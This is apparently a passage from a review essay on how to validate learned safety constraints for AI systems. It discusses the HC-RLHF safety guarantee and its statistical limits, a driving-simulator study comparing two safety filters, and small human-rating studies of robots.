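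Under the theorem, the algorithm returns an unsafe model with a probability of at most 10%. A model counts as unsafe if its average learned cost is above zero, so a model that passes can still give a few terrible answers, as in Safe RLHF. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. Finally, it assumes that the average cost follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples but less so when rare answers have extremely high costs.

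Another problem is that the cost model in this study learns only from comparisons between answers, which don't set the overall level of cost. It also drops the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses to push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Unless something else sets the level, the test is rigorous but its limit of zero is arbitrary.

To check the theorem, the researchers repeated the procedure 30 times with resampled data and found no failures. By the calculation above, this puts the failure rate below about 10%, which is just enough to match the theorem's guarantee if the 30 trials count as independent. But every model passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test would reject an unsafe one. On 100 prompts, GPT-4, another language model, rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's 29% of the time. The cost model used people's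 judgements, but the researchers didn't ask people to judge the results.

### Asking people about the result

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the recent experiments with people, in which 83 volunteers raced cars in a realistic driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Some of them drove with a safety filter that could adjust their steering, throttle and braking. The researchers defined failure by hand, as leaving the track or touching another car, instead of having the filter learn what is dangerous by watching people. A neural network then spent three weeks learning in the simulator how to avoid failure.

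The study compared two ways of using this network. A "last-resort" filter takes over completely at the last moment when it can still prevent a failure. A smoother filter starts earlier and changes the driver's input as little as it can. Twenty-nine people drove with each filter, and 25 drove with none. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their assigned filter or none, then five more without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all three groups only that they might get assistance. This let them separate the filter's effect from the effects of practice and of believing that a computer was helping.

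Drivers with the smoother filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers without help, though the reduction in collisions alone was not significant. The two filters didn't differ significantly in failures. But drivers with the smoother filter felt more in control and were more satisfied than those with the last-resort filter, even though the smoother filter intervened more often, 30% of the time compared with 20%. Its corrections were smaller, averaging 0.18 compared with 0.31.

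Both filters used the same network, so the difference in users' ratings must come from how each filter acted on the network's output. Asking users whether they feel safe can therefore be a misleading way to validate a learned constraint. A robot that brakes gently could get good ratings even if its constraint is wrong, and abrupt braking could lower the ratings of a correct one. The racing study also counted failures in the simulator, so it did not rely on ratings alone. It is a good example of how to test a signal learned from people, since it compared a group using the learned signal with a group using a hand-written one. However, the volunteers all came from one university, and none of them could get hurt.

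Most 2026 studies with human participants are smaller or measure something else. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) had five people per scenario rate the safety of caregiving robots, with and without constraints on the robots' behaviour. It left out the unconstrained version when the robot handled sharp tools, because that version would have been too dangerous. That was the right decision, but it means there is no comparison where constraints matter most. The sample is also very small. Even if all five people had approved of a robot, up to 45% of the population they came from might disapprove, by the same reasoning as for clean runs.

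In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), 44 people gave feedback to a robot in virtual reality, either when they chose to or when the system prompted them. The researchers measured how safe and in control they felt, but not whether the robot could learn the right rule from their feedback.

*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) has a more useful design. In two phases, 80 people watched videos of a robot guiding someone. Each person saw ten original videos and ten in which the robot behaved differently in the same scenarios. Participants guessed how competent the person following the robot thought it was. But researchers could use the same kind of pairs to test a safety signal, by changing a robot's behaviour in a way that the signal scores as safer and asking people whether they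 agree.

The most informative pairs would be those on which plausible rules disagree. The researchers would learn little by showing Ruth a robot that puts her pots on the counter, because she would approve whether the shelf is dangerous or just too high for her. They could distinguish the two by showing her a robot that puts the pots on the shelf and asking what is wrong with that. Her answer would give only her own view, so for the delivery van that passes a school, they would also have to ask the parents on the street.
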